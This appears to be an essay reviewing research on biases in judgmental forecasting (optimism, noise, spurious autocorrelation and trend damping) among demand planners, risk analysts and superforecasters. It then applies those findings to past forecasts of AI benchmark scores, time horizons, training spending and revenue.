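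Eroglu and Croxton (2010), in *Biases in judgmental adjustments of statistical forecasts*, examined optimism, anchoring and overreaction in people's adjustments to statistical forecasts. Personality and motivation had significant effects on these biases, but work locus of control, or how far people believe they control what happens to them at work, did not. Personality made no difference in the study on the poster, but those participants were forecasting from a graph, without a statistical forecast to accept or change.

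Experience also mattered in Eroglu and Croxton's study, but there it was related to whether people were willing to adjust the forecast at all. This willingness can affect bias indirectly. Suppose Ines and Tomas each add 5 kettles too many whenever they adjust a forecast that was right on average. If Ines adjusts every month and Tomas one month in five, her forecasts will be 5 too high on average and his only 1 too high, even though they are equally optimistic when they adjust. A comparison in which everyone has to produce a forecast from scratch would miss this difference.

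Some differences between forecasters seem to be stable and not to depend on job role. The Rotterdam School of Management (2016) describes experiments in which Clint Pennings had 357 students and 72 forecasting professionals play a sales or operations manager and forecast sales over 18 periods. About three-quarters were "chasers", who reacted strongly to the latest sales and gave little weight to their own earlier forecasts. The rest were "smoothers", who reacted less and stayed closer to their earlier forecasts. People kept the same style in whichever role they played.

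The School's account doesn't separate students from professionals, so it can't show whether professionals chase less. But it is evidence against reading De Baets and Vanderheyden's result to mean that everyone makes the same errors to the same degree. Forecasters can differ a lot even if neither their experience nor a personality test predicts how.

### National risk analysts

Experts have the clearest advantage in avoiding confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested people who help a European government estimate the probability and impact of floods, wars, pandemics and other threats.

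The questions tested whether people looked for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Suppose Ines hears that every faulty kettle came from the northern factory. She could test this claim by checking where the faulty kettles were made, or whether any kettles from the southern factory are faulty. If she only inspects kettles from the northern factory, nothing she finds can refute it. Half of the questions were about national risks. People scored from 0 (no confirmation bias) to 1 (confirmation bias on every question).

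The researchers obtained usable answers from 56 analysts, more than half of all such analysts in the country, and from 116 master's students in risk-related programmes. Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, both on questions about risk and on other questions. The analysts' average bias scores were still at least 0.35 on every part of the test, compared with at least 0.45 for students. The test statistic implies that the groups differed by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. If expertise reduced trend damping by that much, a comparison of 50 experts and 64 novices would detect it about 99% of the time.

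Heerma van Voss and colleagues expected the analysts' advantage to disappear outside their own subject, but it didn't, which supports the idea that expertise can go with better habits of judgment in general. But confirmation bias is not one of the four forecasting errors, and nobody in the study forecast a series. An analyst might test hypotheses carefully and still produce a jagged forecast for the next six months. The analysts were also no better at noticing their own biases. Both groups rated themselves less biased than the average person, to a similar degree, and these ratings were unrelated to how much confirmation bias people showed.

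We also don't know whether their work made the analysts less biased. The analysts were 43 years old on average and had 19 years of work experience, while the students were 23 and had one year. The difference in bias remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience and other characteristics, but such controls can do little when the groups barely overlap. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* describes two reasons why experienced people might be less biased: experience may teach them, or markets may weed out those who decide badly. A government ministry chose these analysts, so similar selection could explain some or all of their advantage.

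People may be able to learn to avoid confirmation bias. It fell by similar amounts in both groups after about 40 minutes of training, which included an exercise based on the Challenger space shuttle launch. But everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions.

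## Conditions under which expertise helps

In De Baets and Vanderheyden's study, experts did no better than novices at extending unlabelled graphs. But firms employ demand planners for knowledge that such graphs leave out. Ines, for example, is expected to know when a supermarket is about to promote kettles. Several studies have measured the effect of this kind of knowledge, and most found that it makes forecasts more accurate. The findings on whether it also reduces bias are much less favourable to experts.

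### Knowing the product and knowing the method

*The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting* (Sanders and Ritzman, 1992) compared business practitioners with students on 22 real series. The practitioners knew their industry and products well but did not know formal methods. The students knew nothing about the products, and only some had taken a forecasting course. The practitioners forecast better in almost every comparison, and the course seemed to make little difference.

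Everyone's forecasts got worse as the series became more variable, but the practitioners' advantage grew. This makes sense if the practitioners knew the causes of much of the variation. Jumps caused by large customer orders, for example, look like noise to a student, but someone who has heard about an order can predict the jump.

No amount of training would have let the students predict such jumps, so the most volatile series can't show whether training helps. In *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations*, Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes therefore re-examined the results without the five series whose standard deviation was more than 1.34 times their mean. The trained students had the lower typical error in 13 of the remaining 17 series. If training made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 2.5% of the time. However, the average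 gain was only 1.8%, and the researchers chose which series to exclude after seeing the results.

Practitioners and students differ in many ways besides what they know about products. *The use of non‐time series information in sales forecasting* (Edmundson, Lawrence and O'Connor, 1988) avoided this problem by comparing two sets of forecasts from the same staff at a large manufacturer of consumable goods. The first set was the forecasts that marketing, sales and production staff had agreed for 18 products, and the second was forecasts they made when denied specific knowledge of the products. Product knowledge made the forecasts significantly more accurate. Without it, the staff did no better than methods that used only past sales figures, despite their experience of forecasting in the industry.

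The benefit came from contextual knowledge, such as news of a coming promotion, rather than from general familiarity with the trade. The official forecasts also beat averages of judgmental and statistical forecasts made from the past figures alone, so their advantage didn't come just from pooling several opinions.

Contextual knowledge matters most when a temporary change is coming. *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* (Sanders and Ritzman, 1991) found that, for business series, judgment was better than statistical methods at estimating the size, start and duration of temporary changes, while statistical methods were better when the pattern stayed constant. A simple rule for switching between the two significantly reduced error. Under such a rule, a forecaster would override the software in the month of a promotion, for example, and otherwise leave it alone.

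### What planners do to a statistical forecast

Most demand planners adjust the forecasts their software produces. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 forecasts from a pharmaceutical manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff from several departments then met and could change it. The researchers had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales, so they could see how each change affected accuracy.

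*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a food company that changed more than 90% of its forecasts and a pharmaceutical company that held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of staff time. Many of the changes were tiny, and the planners seemed to make them only to show that they had reviewed the forecasts.

The results depended heavily on the direction of the change:

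| Forecasts that planners changed | Mean error, software | Mean error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When the manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because some increases produced very large errors. Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts. If Ines forecasts 200 kettles and sells 50, her error is 300% of sales, but if she forecasts 50 and sells 200, it is 75%. But the retailer's increases also doubled the median error, which a few extreme cases can't explain.

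Planners at the three manufacturers reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points across all the forecasts they raised or lowered. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. That figure is an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts the planners changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

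Larger changes were more often in the right direction. The larger half of the manufacturers' increases moved the forecast towards actual sales 74% of the time, and the smaller half only 55%, little better than chance. Planners presumably make large changes only when they have reliable information. Fildes and Goodwin concluded that small changes generally waste time. But when Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half of the changes from later data, accuracy did not improve. Small changes do little harm individually, and many of the small reductions were useful.

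The same pattern appears outside these four firms. In *Business forecasting methods* (Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), a forecaster at an American maker of medical equipment said that two-thirds of his company's changes to forecasts were increases, which generally made errors larger, while reductions made them much smaller. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically reduced bias and error for only just over half of the products, and increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse.

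That analysis also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that had little or nothing to do with future sales. The older studies found large benefits from contextual knowledge, but they compared people who had it with people who had none, such as Sanders and Ritzman's students and Edmundson's staff without product knowledge. The planners were compared with software that had already extracted the pattern from past sales. Having useful information about a few products doesn't justify changing the forecasts for most of them.

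### Why raised forecasts end up too high

The manufacturers' planners were generally right about which forecasts needed raising, but raised them too much. In those cases, the software's forecast was too low by a median of 9.8% of sales, and the planners' final forecast was too high by a median of 9.4%. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, since planners find it hard not to be hopeful about a promotion, especially when colleagues in marketing are enthusiastic. Where planners lowered forecasts, the software's forecast had been too high by a median of 14.0%, and the final forecast was too low by only 2.2%.

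Overreaction to news could make raised forecasts too high, but it should also make lowered ones too low by a similar amount. Optimism alone would leave both too high. Raised forecasts were 9.4 points too high and lowered ones 2.2 points too low, which fits a mixture of 5.8 points of overreaction in either direction and 3.6 points of optimism. The increases were larger than the reductions, though, so the planners may have had more room to overreact to good news. If overreaction grows in proportion to the size of the change, the same figures imply about 2.5 points of optimism.

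The overreaction needn't be a psychological tendency either. If Ines's impressions of next month's sales are right on average but vary at random, she will raise a forecast most often when her impression is too high, so her raised forecasts will be too high on average and her lowered ones too low. But random variation affects increases and reductions alike, so it doesn't explain why the manufacturers' increases were so much less accurate than their reductions.

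Some of the asymmetry arose because the retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, a level that sales would rarely exceed. If expected sales are 500 and the shop needs 550 in stock to be safe, 550 is a sensible order but too high as a forecast. The pharmaceutical company also preferred to forecast too high. In the introduction to their special issue, Fildes and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, which found that people overestimate sales because they fail to separate a sales forecast from a plan for meeting demand.

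Office politics can bias forecasts in either direction. Goodwin and colleagues' interviewees described inflating forecasts to please senior managers and keeping them low so that the sales team could beat them. We therefore can't tell from the company records how much of the excess was sincere optimism. The records do show that forecasts were strongly biased upward when the news was good, even though the planners had access to market news and said they wanted accurate forecasts.

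The same records contain some evidence on trend damping. Planners tended to treat the change between the last two months as the trend. They adjusted forecasts against a recent fall slightly more often than against a recent rise, which could reflect damping or optimism. Adjustments in the direction of the latest movement reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, while adjustments against it made little difference. Contextual knowledge seems to have helped these planners when it gave them a reason to expect a movement to continue, perhaps because a promotion had already begun to affect sales.

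### Regular environments and prompt feedback

People who forecast hundreds of products every month may not learn that their increases are too large, because practice alone isn't enough. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long been on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, set out the conditions for such learning in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

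James Shanteau compared professions in *Competence in Experts* (1992). Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to perform badly. He attributed the difference largely to their tasks. Experts did better when they judged physical things instead of human behaviour, and when problems recurred, could be broken into parts and came with feedback.

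Weather forecasting meets these conditions unusually well. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and it should rain on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe weather forecasters' probabilities of rain as remarkably accurate and suggest that continual, unambiguous feedback is one reason, though they call the evidence for this less than conclusive. Weather forecasters also have good physical models, which would help even without feedback.

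Long-range political forecasting meets these conditions poorly. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, describes how he collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years. The experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Most had doctorates, and the group averaged 12 years of experience.

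The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. Forecasters with more years of experience were no more accurate, and experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. These results are what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, although they don't show which condition was missing. Some political events may be so irregular that no amount of feedback would help.

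Tetlock found that experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Those he called hedgehogs organise everything around one big idea, while foxes draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better and learned more from surprises. When events went against an expert, Tetlock used the expert's own earlier probabilities to calculate how far their beliefs should have moved. Foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence required a fall from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 52% and a typical hedgehog to about 64%.

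Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given, and foxes did this less. An expert who misremembers a forecast this way gets no useful feedback from the outcome, however clear it is.

Ines could avoid that by writing her forecasts down, but she might still need patience. Her errors on kettle sales vary around their average with a variance of 22: 9 from her own noise and 13 from sales. After n months, the standard error of her average miss is √(22/n). A bias stands out fairly clearly once it is twice the standard error, which requires

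n = 4 × 22 / bias²

A bias of 4 kettles would show up after about six months, but a bias of 1 kettle would take 88 months (more than seven years), and the trend might well change by then. Someone who forecasts rain daily collects 88 results in three months, while a political analyst who forecasts one national election every four years would need 352 years to collect as many.

Demand planners get sales figures every month for hundreds of products, so their work should be closer to weather forecasting than to political forecasting. But Fildes and colleagues found that the four companies' software gave planners no reliable way to see whether their past changes to forecasts had helped. Three of the systems let planners record their reasons, but the planners rarely wrote useful notes and couldn't explain old changes from them. After changing a forecast in the wrong direction, the manufacturers'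 planners got the direction wrong in 33.0% of their changes the next month, compared with 31.6% of all changes, so they don't appear to have learned from the mistake. Barely half of the organisations that Goodwin and colleagues surveyed in 2020 and 2021 checked whether such changes improved their forecasts.

### Telling people which way they err

Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes tested whether better feedback would help people who already had technical knowledge. They recruited 105 engineering students in Athens who were taking a forecasting course, and used 16 real quarterly series from the M3 competition. Each series had a trend, a seasonal pattern, both or neither.

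Each student forecast eight of the series without help, seeing six years of data and forecasting the seventh. For the other eight, they first saw three years of data and forecast the fourth. They then saw the actual values for the fourth year and a bar chart of their errors, and forecast the fifth and sixth years in the same way. The researchers compared only the forecasts for the seventh year, by which time the students had seen the same six years of data as in the unaided task.

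Signed bars showed 52 students the size of each error and whether the forecast had been too high or too low. The other 53 saw only the size. Suppose Ines's last four forecasts were 4, 5, 3 and 4 kettles too low. She could see from signed bars that she should raise the next one, but from unsigned bars she would learn only that she misses by about 4, which might be the best anyone could do.

Practice with feedback reduced the typical error by 3.8%. Feedback showing signed errors reduced it by 4.9%, which was statistically significant, and feedback showing unsigned errors reduced it by 3.9%, which was not. Petropoulos and colleagues concluded that people should get feedback on their bias rather than their accuracy. However, the two reductions differ by only one percentage point, and the researchers compared each type of feedback with unaided forecasting, not with the other type. The gap was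 wider for seasonal series, where signed feedback reduced error by 2.3% and unsigned feedback increased it by 11.8%, but neither change was significant.

Students received every individual error because averages can hide a bias. Someone who always forecasts 10 too low in winter and 10 too high in summer has an average error of zero.

Feedback seems to have reduced damping on trended series. On the four series with a trend and no seasonal pattern, it made no improvement in the first two quarters of the final year but reduced the error by 15.7% in the last two. Damping grows with the horizon, so reducing it should help most with distant periods. However, that result wasn't significant either, and the researchers measured total error, not the slope of the forecasts. In the feedback task, students also forecast each series four times instead of once, so practice alone might have helped.

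Students who rated their own expertise more highly made larger errors. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's tournament data, self-ratings did not predict accuracy, so asking forecasters how good they are is a poor way for a firm to choose them.

Feedback doesn't always stop people from making unnecessary changes to forecasts. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept altering statistical forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing their accuracy and costing them money. Petropoulos and colleagues also warn that seeing only the latest outcome may encourage people to react to its random part, so clear feedback could make spurious autocorrelation worse.

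### Selecting and training good forecasters

An organisation can look for people who already forecast well instead of improving the forecasters it has. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers for a forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011. They put each season's superforecasters in teams, and their group beat its competitors, including intelligence analysts.

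A season's results reflect luck as well as skill. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, similar to what Atanasov and Himmelstein found for ranks, the same people would average about 1 standard deviation above the mean in the next season, which is still a large advantage. But superforecasters also worked together after they were selected, so their later results combine individual skill with the benefits of good colleagues.

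Tetlock concluded that mindset matters more than expertise. He based his account of the superforecasters' habits, such as changing their minds when facts change, on interviews with them, but those interviews can't show that less accurate forecasters think differently. One of the habits has better support. According to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, the best political forecasters start from a base rate (how often similar events happen) and then adjust for the case at hand. A base rate alone would have been more accurate than the trial investigators' forecasts of their closing dates.

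People can learn such habits to some extent. Axt and To report that social science students improved more at statistical reasoning over their degrees than humanities or natural science students did. In another study, brief training in logical reasoning worked only when it combined abstract principles with worked examples. It remains uncertain whether such lessons carry over to unfamiliar problems.

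To find out what lies behind better scores, Satopää and colleagues built the bias, information and noise model. It treats each event as depending on a hidden score, the sum of many causes, and the event happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster sees some of the causes, mistakes some irrelevant things for causes, and may lean towards or away from expecting events to happen. Her stated probability is

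p = Φ((signal + bias + noise) / √(1 − γ))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The signal is the part of the score that comes from causes she can see. Information, γ, is the share of the variation in the score that those causes explain, from 0 to 1. Noise is random and has a variance δ. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they estimate the values that best fit a large set of forecasts and outcomes.

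Reducing noise can improve a forecaster's accuracy more than adding knowledge. A hypothetical forecaster predicts events that happen half the time, has no bias, knows causes that explain 40% of the variation and has a noise variance of 0.3. Her expected Brier score is 0.226, only a little better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. If she removed the noise by using her existing knowledge consistently, her score would improve to 0.185. If she learned enough to explain 60% of the variation but kept the noise, it would improve only to 0.195.

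Satopää and colleagues applied the model to three ways of improving tournament forecasts: training in probability, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters. Noise reduction contributed to the gains from all three.

Such divisions depend on the model's assumptions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same statistical model to compare language models trained under different scoring rules. The contributions from bias, information and noise add up to the improvement that the statistical model implies, which differed from the measured improvement by one or two percent of the original Brier score. Some of the language models became less biased and better informed but also noisier, which offset part of the benefit, so forecasters don't necessarily improve in all three respects together.

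The model's terms are also broader than the four errors. In the model, bias means a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low across all events. Someone who overestimates the chance of good outcomes and underestimates the chance of bad ones could have no bias in this sense and still be very optimistic. Noise means inconsistency in judging probabilities, and someone with little of it might still draw a jagged line when forecasting six months of sales.

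### Which errors each condition reduces

The table below marks a cell as "helps" or "does not help" only where researchers have measured the error, or something close to it, and made a suitable comparison. De Baets and Vanderheyden's null result fits none of the columns because they apparently defined experts by occupation.

Contextual knowledge has not prevented optimism among demand planners, whose forecasts were too high after they raised them in response to good news. The nearest evidence on whether technical knowledge reduces spurious autocorrelation comes from Bao and colleagues, whose financial analysts, trained in statistics, forecast random walks no better than students did. This evidence is weak because the students attended an elite university and may also have known some statistics. The only clear benefit in the table is that forecasters with a proven record make less noisy probability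 forecasts.

Feedback nearly qualifies as a second condition under which expertise helps. The Athens experiment suggests that feedback may reduce trend damping, but confirming this would require a significant change in the slope of people's forecasts. No one has shown that superforecasters damp steep trends less than other people do, and such damping would matter a good deal in forecasts of AI.

| Error | Contextual knowledge | Technical knowledge | Feedback | Proven record |
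|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Does not help | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Added noise | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps |
| Spurious autocorrelation | Untested | Does not help | Untested | Untested |
| Trend damping | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

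## Forecasts of AI capabilities

In experiments on trend damping, people underestimate how far steep trends will continue. Many measures of AI have risen steeply, so these experiments suggest that judgmental forecasts of those measures will be too low. Each step of this argument needs some qualification.

The first premise has good support from laboratory experiments, in which people damped both linear and accelerating trends and badly underestimated compound growth. But they were judging by eye, whereas many people who forecast AI fit trends to data and extend them by calculation. For example, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines separate forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue it earns and how long a task it can complete. Its forecasters still had to weight the three by judgment, but the experiments don't show whether people are too cautious when they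 weight forecasts.

The second premise is true of some measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a software task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. Other measures were flat for a while and then jumped, so forecasters had no steep trend to damp.

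The argument also assumes that the trends will continue. Damping improved forecasts in the Makridakis competitions because many trends faded, and it would improve forecasts of AI too if progress slowed.

### Damping and acceleration

A forecast may turn out too low because the forecaster damped the trend or because the trend steepened afterwards. We can tell which by extrapolating the trend from the data available on the day of the forecast. If the forecast is below that extrapolation, the forecaster damped the trend, and if the outcome is above it, growth accelerated.

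Suppose the best AI system can complete tasks that take a person 60 minutes, and that this length has been doubling every four months. If the trend continues, it will reach 480 minutes in a year. Someone who expects a doubling every eight months would forecast about 170 minutes (60 × 2^1.5) in a year, and would expect 480 minutes only after two years.

If the outcome is 480 minutes, damping explains the whole error. If it is 960, growth has accelerated as well, and we can separate the two:

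outcome / forecast = (outcome / extrapolation) × (extrapolation / forecast)

Here the ratio 960/170 is about 5.66, which is a factor of 2 for acceleration multiplied by a factor of 2.83 for damping. We can calculate the damping factor before the outcome is known.

A forecast can also be low because its starting point is too low, as with the kettles. Someone who believes the current length is 40 minutes, but knows how fast it doubles, will be a third below the extrapolation at every horizon. For the forecaster who damps, the shortfall grows from 29% after four months to 50% after eight and 65% after a year.

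The test is harder to apply to scores that can't exceed 100%. If a score rises from 50% to 70% in a year, a straight line gives 90% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after, so some damping is correct near the ceiling. One alternative is to extrapolate the log-odds, the logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. This gives about 84% and then 93%. A forecast of 87% for next year would therefore count as damped relative to the straight line but anti-damped relative to the log-odds extrapolation.

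### Benchmarks with little history

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Two were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. According to a 2023 review in Planned Obsolescence, forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

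The error on MATH is one of the largest in the record, but by the test above it wasn't damping. The best score was about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021 and still about 7% that August. Extrapolating that flat trend would have given 7% for June 2022, further from the actual score than the forecasters' 13%. The best score on MMLU had likewise stayed around 44%. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did.

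One could argue that the forecasters should have extrapolated from older benchmarks, whose scores had sometimes jumped soon after release. That would have given a steeper trend, and the forecasts might look damped against it. When a series is only months old, whether we find damping depends on which trend we compare the forecasts with.

Forecasters made smaller errors on the contest's other two benchmarks. They slightly underestimated performance on video recognition (a forecast of 73.0%, against a result of 75.3%) and overestimated it on recognising images altered to fool the system (70.4%, against 66.6%).

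Scores on MATH and MMLU rose steeply in the year before July 2022. If their log-odds had risen by the same amount over the following year, the scores in June 2023 would have been about 93% on MATH and 85% on MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). When he made his own forecasts, the Hypermind median for MMLU was 72.5%, although he had calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters had damped the trend, which made their forecast much too low. Steinhardt damped the MATH trend heavily and was right to do so, since his forecast was only slightly above the actual score. Each extrapolation rests on only two data points, but together they show how damping could help on one benchmark and hurt on another in the same year.

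A more recent surprise also involved a benchmark with little history. In a late 2025 round of its regular survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

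This apparent five-year error comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out. Each of the four leading models had solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If GPT-5.2 could solve a third of such problems on average, its score on 15 of them would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecasts were probably too low, but nobody could have measured a reliable trend from one solved problem per model.

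### Experts who expected faster change

In 2022 the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who also tried to change each other's minds. They forecast both long-term threats to humanity and nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

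| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. At least part of the error on MATH looks like damping. The score had risen from 7% to 50% in the previous year, and the same growth in log-odds would have taken it to 93% by 2023. By the tournament's final stage, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. But a forecaster might reasonably have treated the earlier jump as a one-off breakthrough.

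Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had already heard of Minerva, the Google system that produced the jump. It appeared at the end of June 2022, close to when participants had to submit their first forecasts. In those forecasts, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. If so, the experts' advantage came from contextual knowledge rather than a better way of handling trends. The superforecasters had time to hear of Minerva before the final stage and raised their forecasts, but remained below the experts.

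Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on two climate questions, which makes it harder to credit the experts with better judgment. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

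Damping can't explain these errors, because someone who damps a falling price trend forecasts too high, and both groups forecast too low. Optimism might explain the errors in both fields, since people worried about human extinction could want cheap hydrogen and slow progress in AI. But it doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because if experts were more optimistic in this sense, they would have expected less progress in AI than superforecasters did. A simpler description is that experts expected faster change in both fields. This made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI, where change came faster than either group expected, and less accurate on climate technology, where it came more slowly.

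Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend or a forecast of no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the result was still no better than trend extrapolation. This fits the idea that people depart from trends more than they should, but many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Simple rules do well on such questions, which provide little evidence about steep trends.

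The tournament's forecasts of spending come closer to a direct test. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training run (the computation that produces a new model) grew by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6% to 11%, and the experts' 6% to 20%. The experts included people from other fields because few AI specialists answered these questions.

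Over eight years, growth of 34% a year multiplies spending by about 10, while growth of 11% multiplies it by 2.3. If Epoch's range describes growth that forecasters could have measured in 2022, both groups damped it severely. Their estimates of current spending can't explain this, because experts put it at $60 million, the same as Epoch, and still expected it to grow much more slowly.

Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Some damping was prudent, because spending can't grow at 91% a year forever, but in 2023 Planned Obsolescence predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's report noted that experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion with other participants.

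### When growth itself speeds up

The AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, surveyed 421 people for their forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and many expected very rapid progress over the following decade. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The second column below includes updated scores for o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out while the survey was still open.

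| Measure | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
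| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but the median forecast was nearly 13 points below the later figure of 72.6%. OSWorld's organisers also changed most of its tasks during the year, so forecasters were predicting a somewhat different test from the one that produced the result.

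The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly because two errors cancelled. Forecasts made before o3's results came out were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The baseline and the final score also came from different sources. OpenAI measured the 24% baseline itself, while Epoch measured the final score and had put o3 at about 19% in its tests.

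A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch thinks they underestimated the scores for two main reasons. Some remarked on how hard the tasks were without extrapolating earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The first reason would produce forecasts much like damped ones, but the second concerns what companies would report rather than what their models could do.

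Revenue forecasts had the largest error, and damping explains very little of it. Many respondents who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is less than the median forecast of $16 billion. But the baseline was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch's better estimate for the end of that year is $6.4 billion, and tripling this gives $19.2 billion. Revenue then grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

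The outdated baseline therefore explains part of the shortfall, and faster growth explains most of the rest. If revenue had already been growing fourfold, the respondents' forecast would have damped the trend slightly, since four times $4.7 billion is $18.8 billion. Even then, growth would have accelerated. Respondents could also have confused annualised revenue, which scales up the latest month, with total revenue for the year. Epoch doubts that this mattered much, because the survey gave the current figure in annualised terms.

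Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made a similar error in her forecast for 2026. In January the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because she thought recent growth might be faster, so she didn't damp the long-run trend. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The increase from the previous model had taken two and a half months, whereas the old trend implied about eight. Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative and that the year-end figure would probably exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

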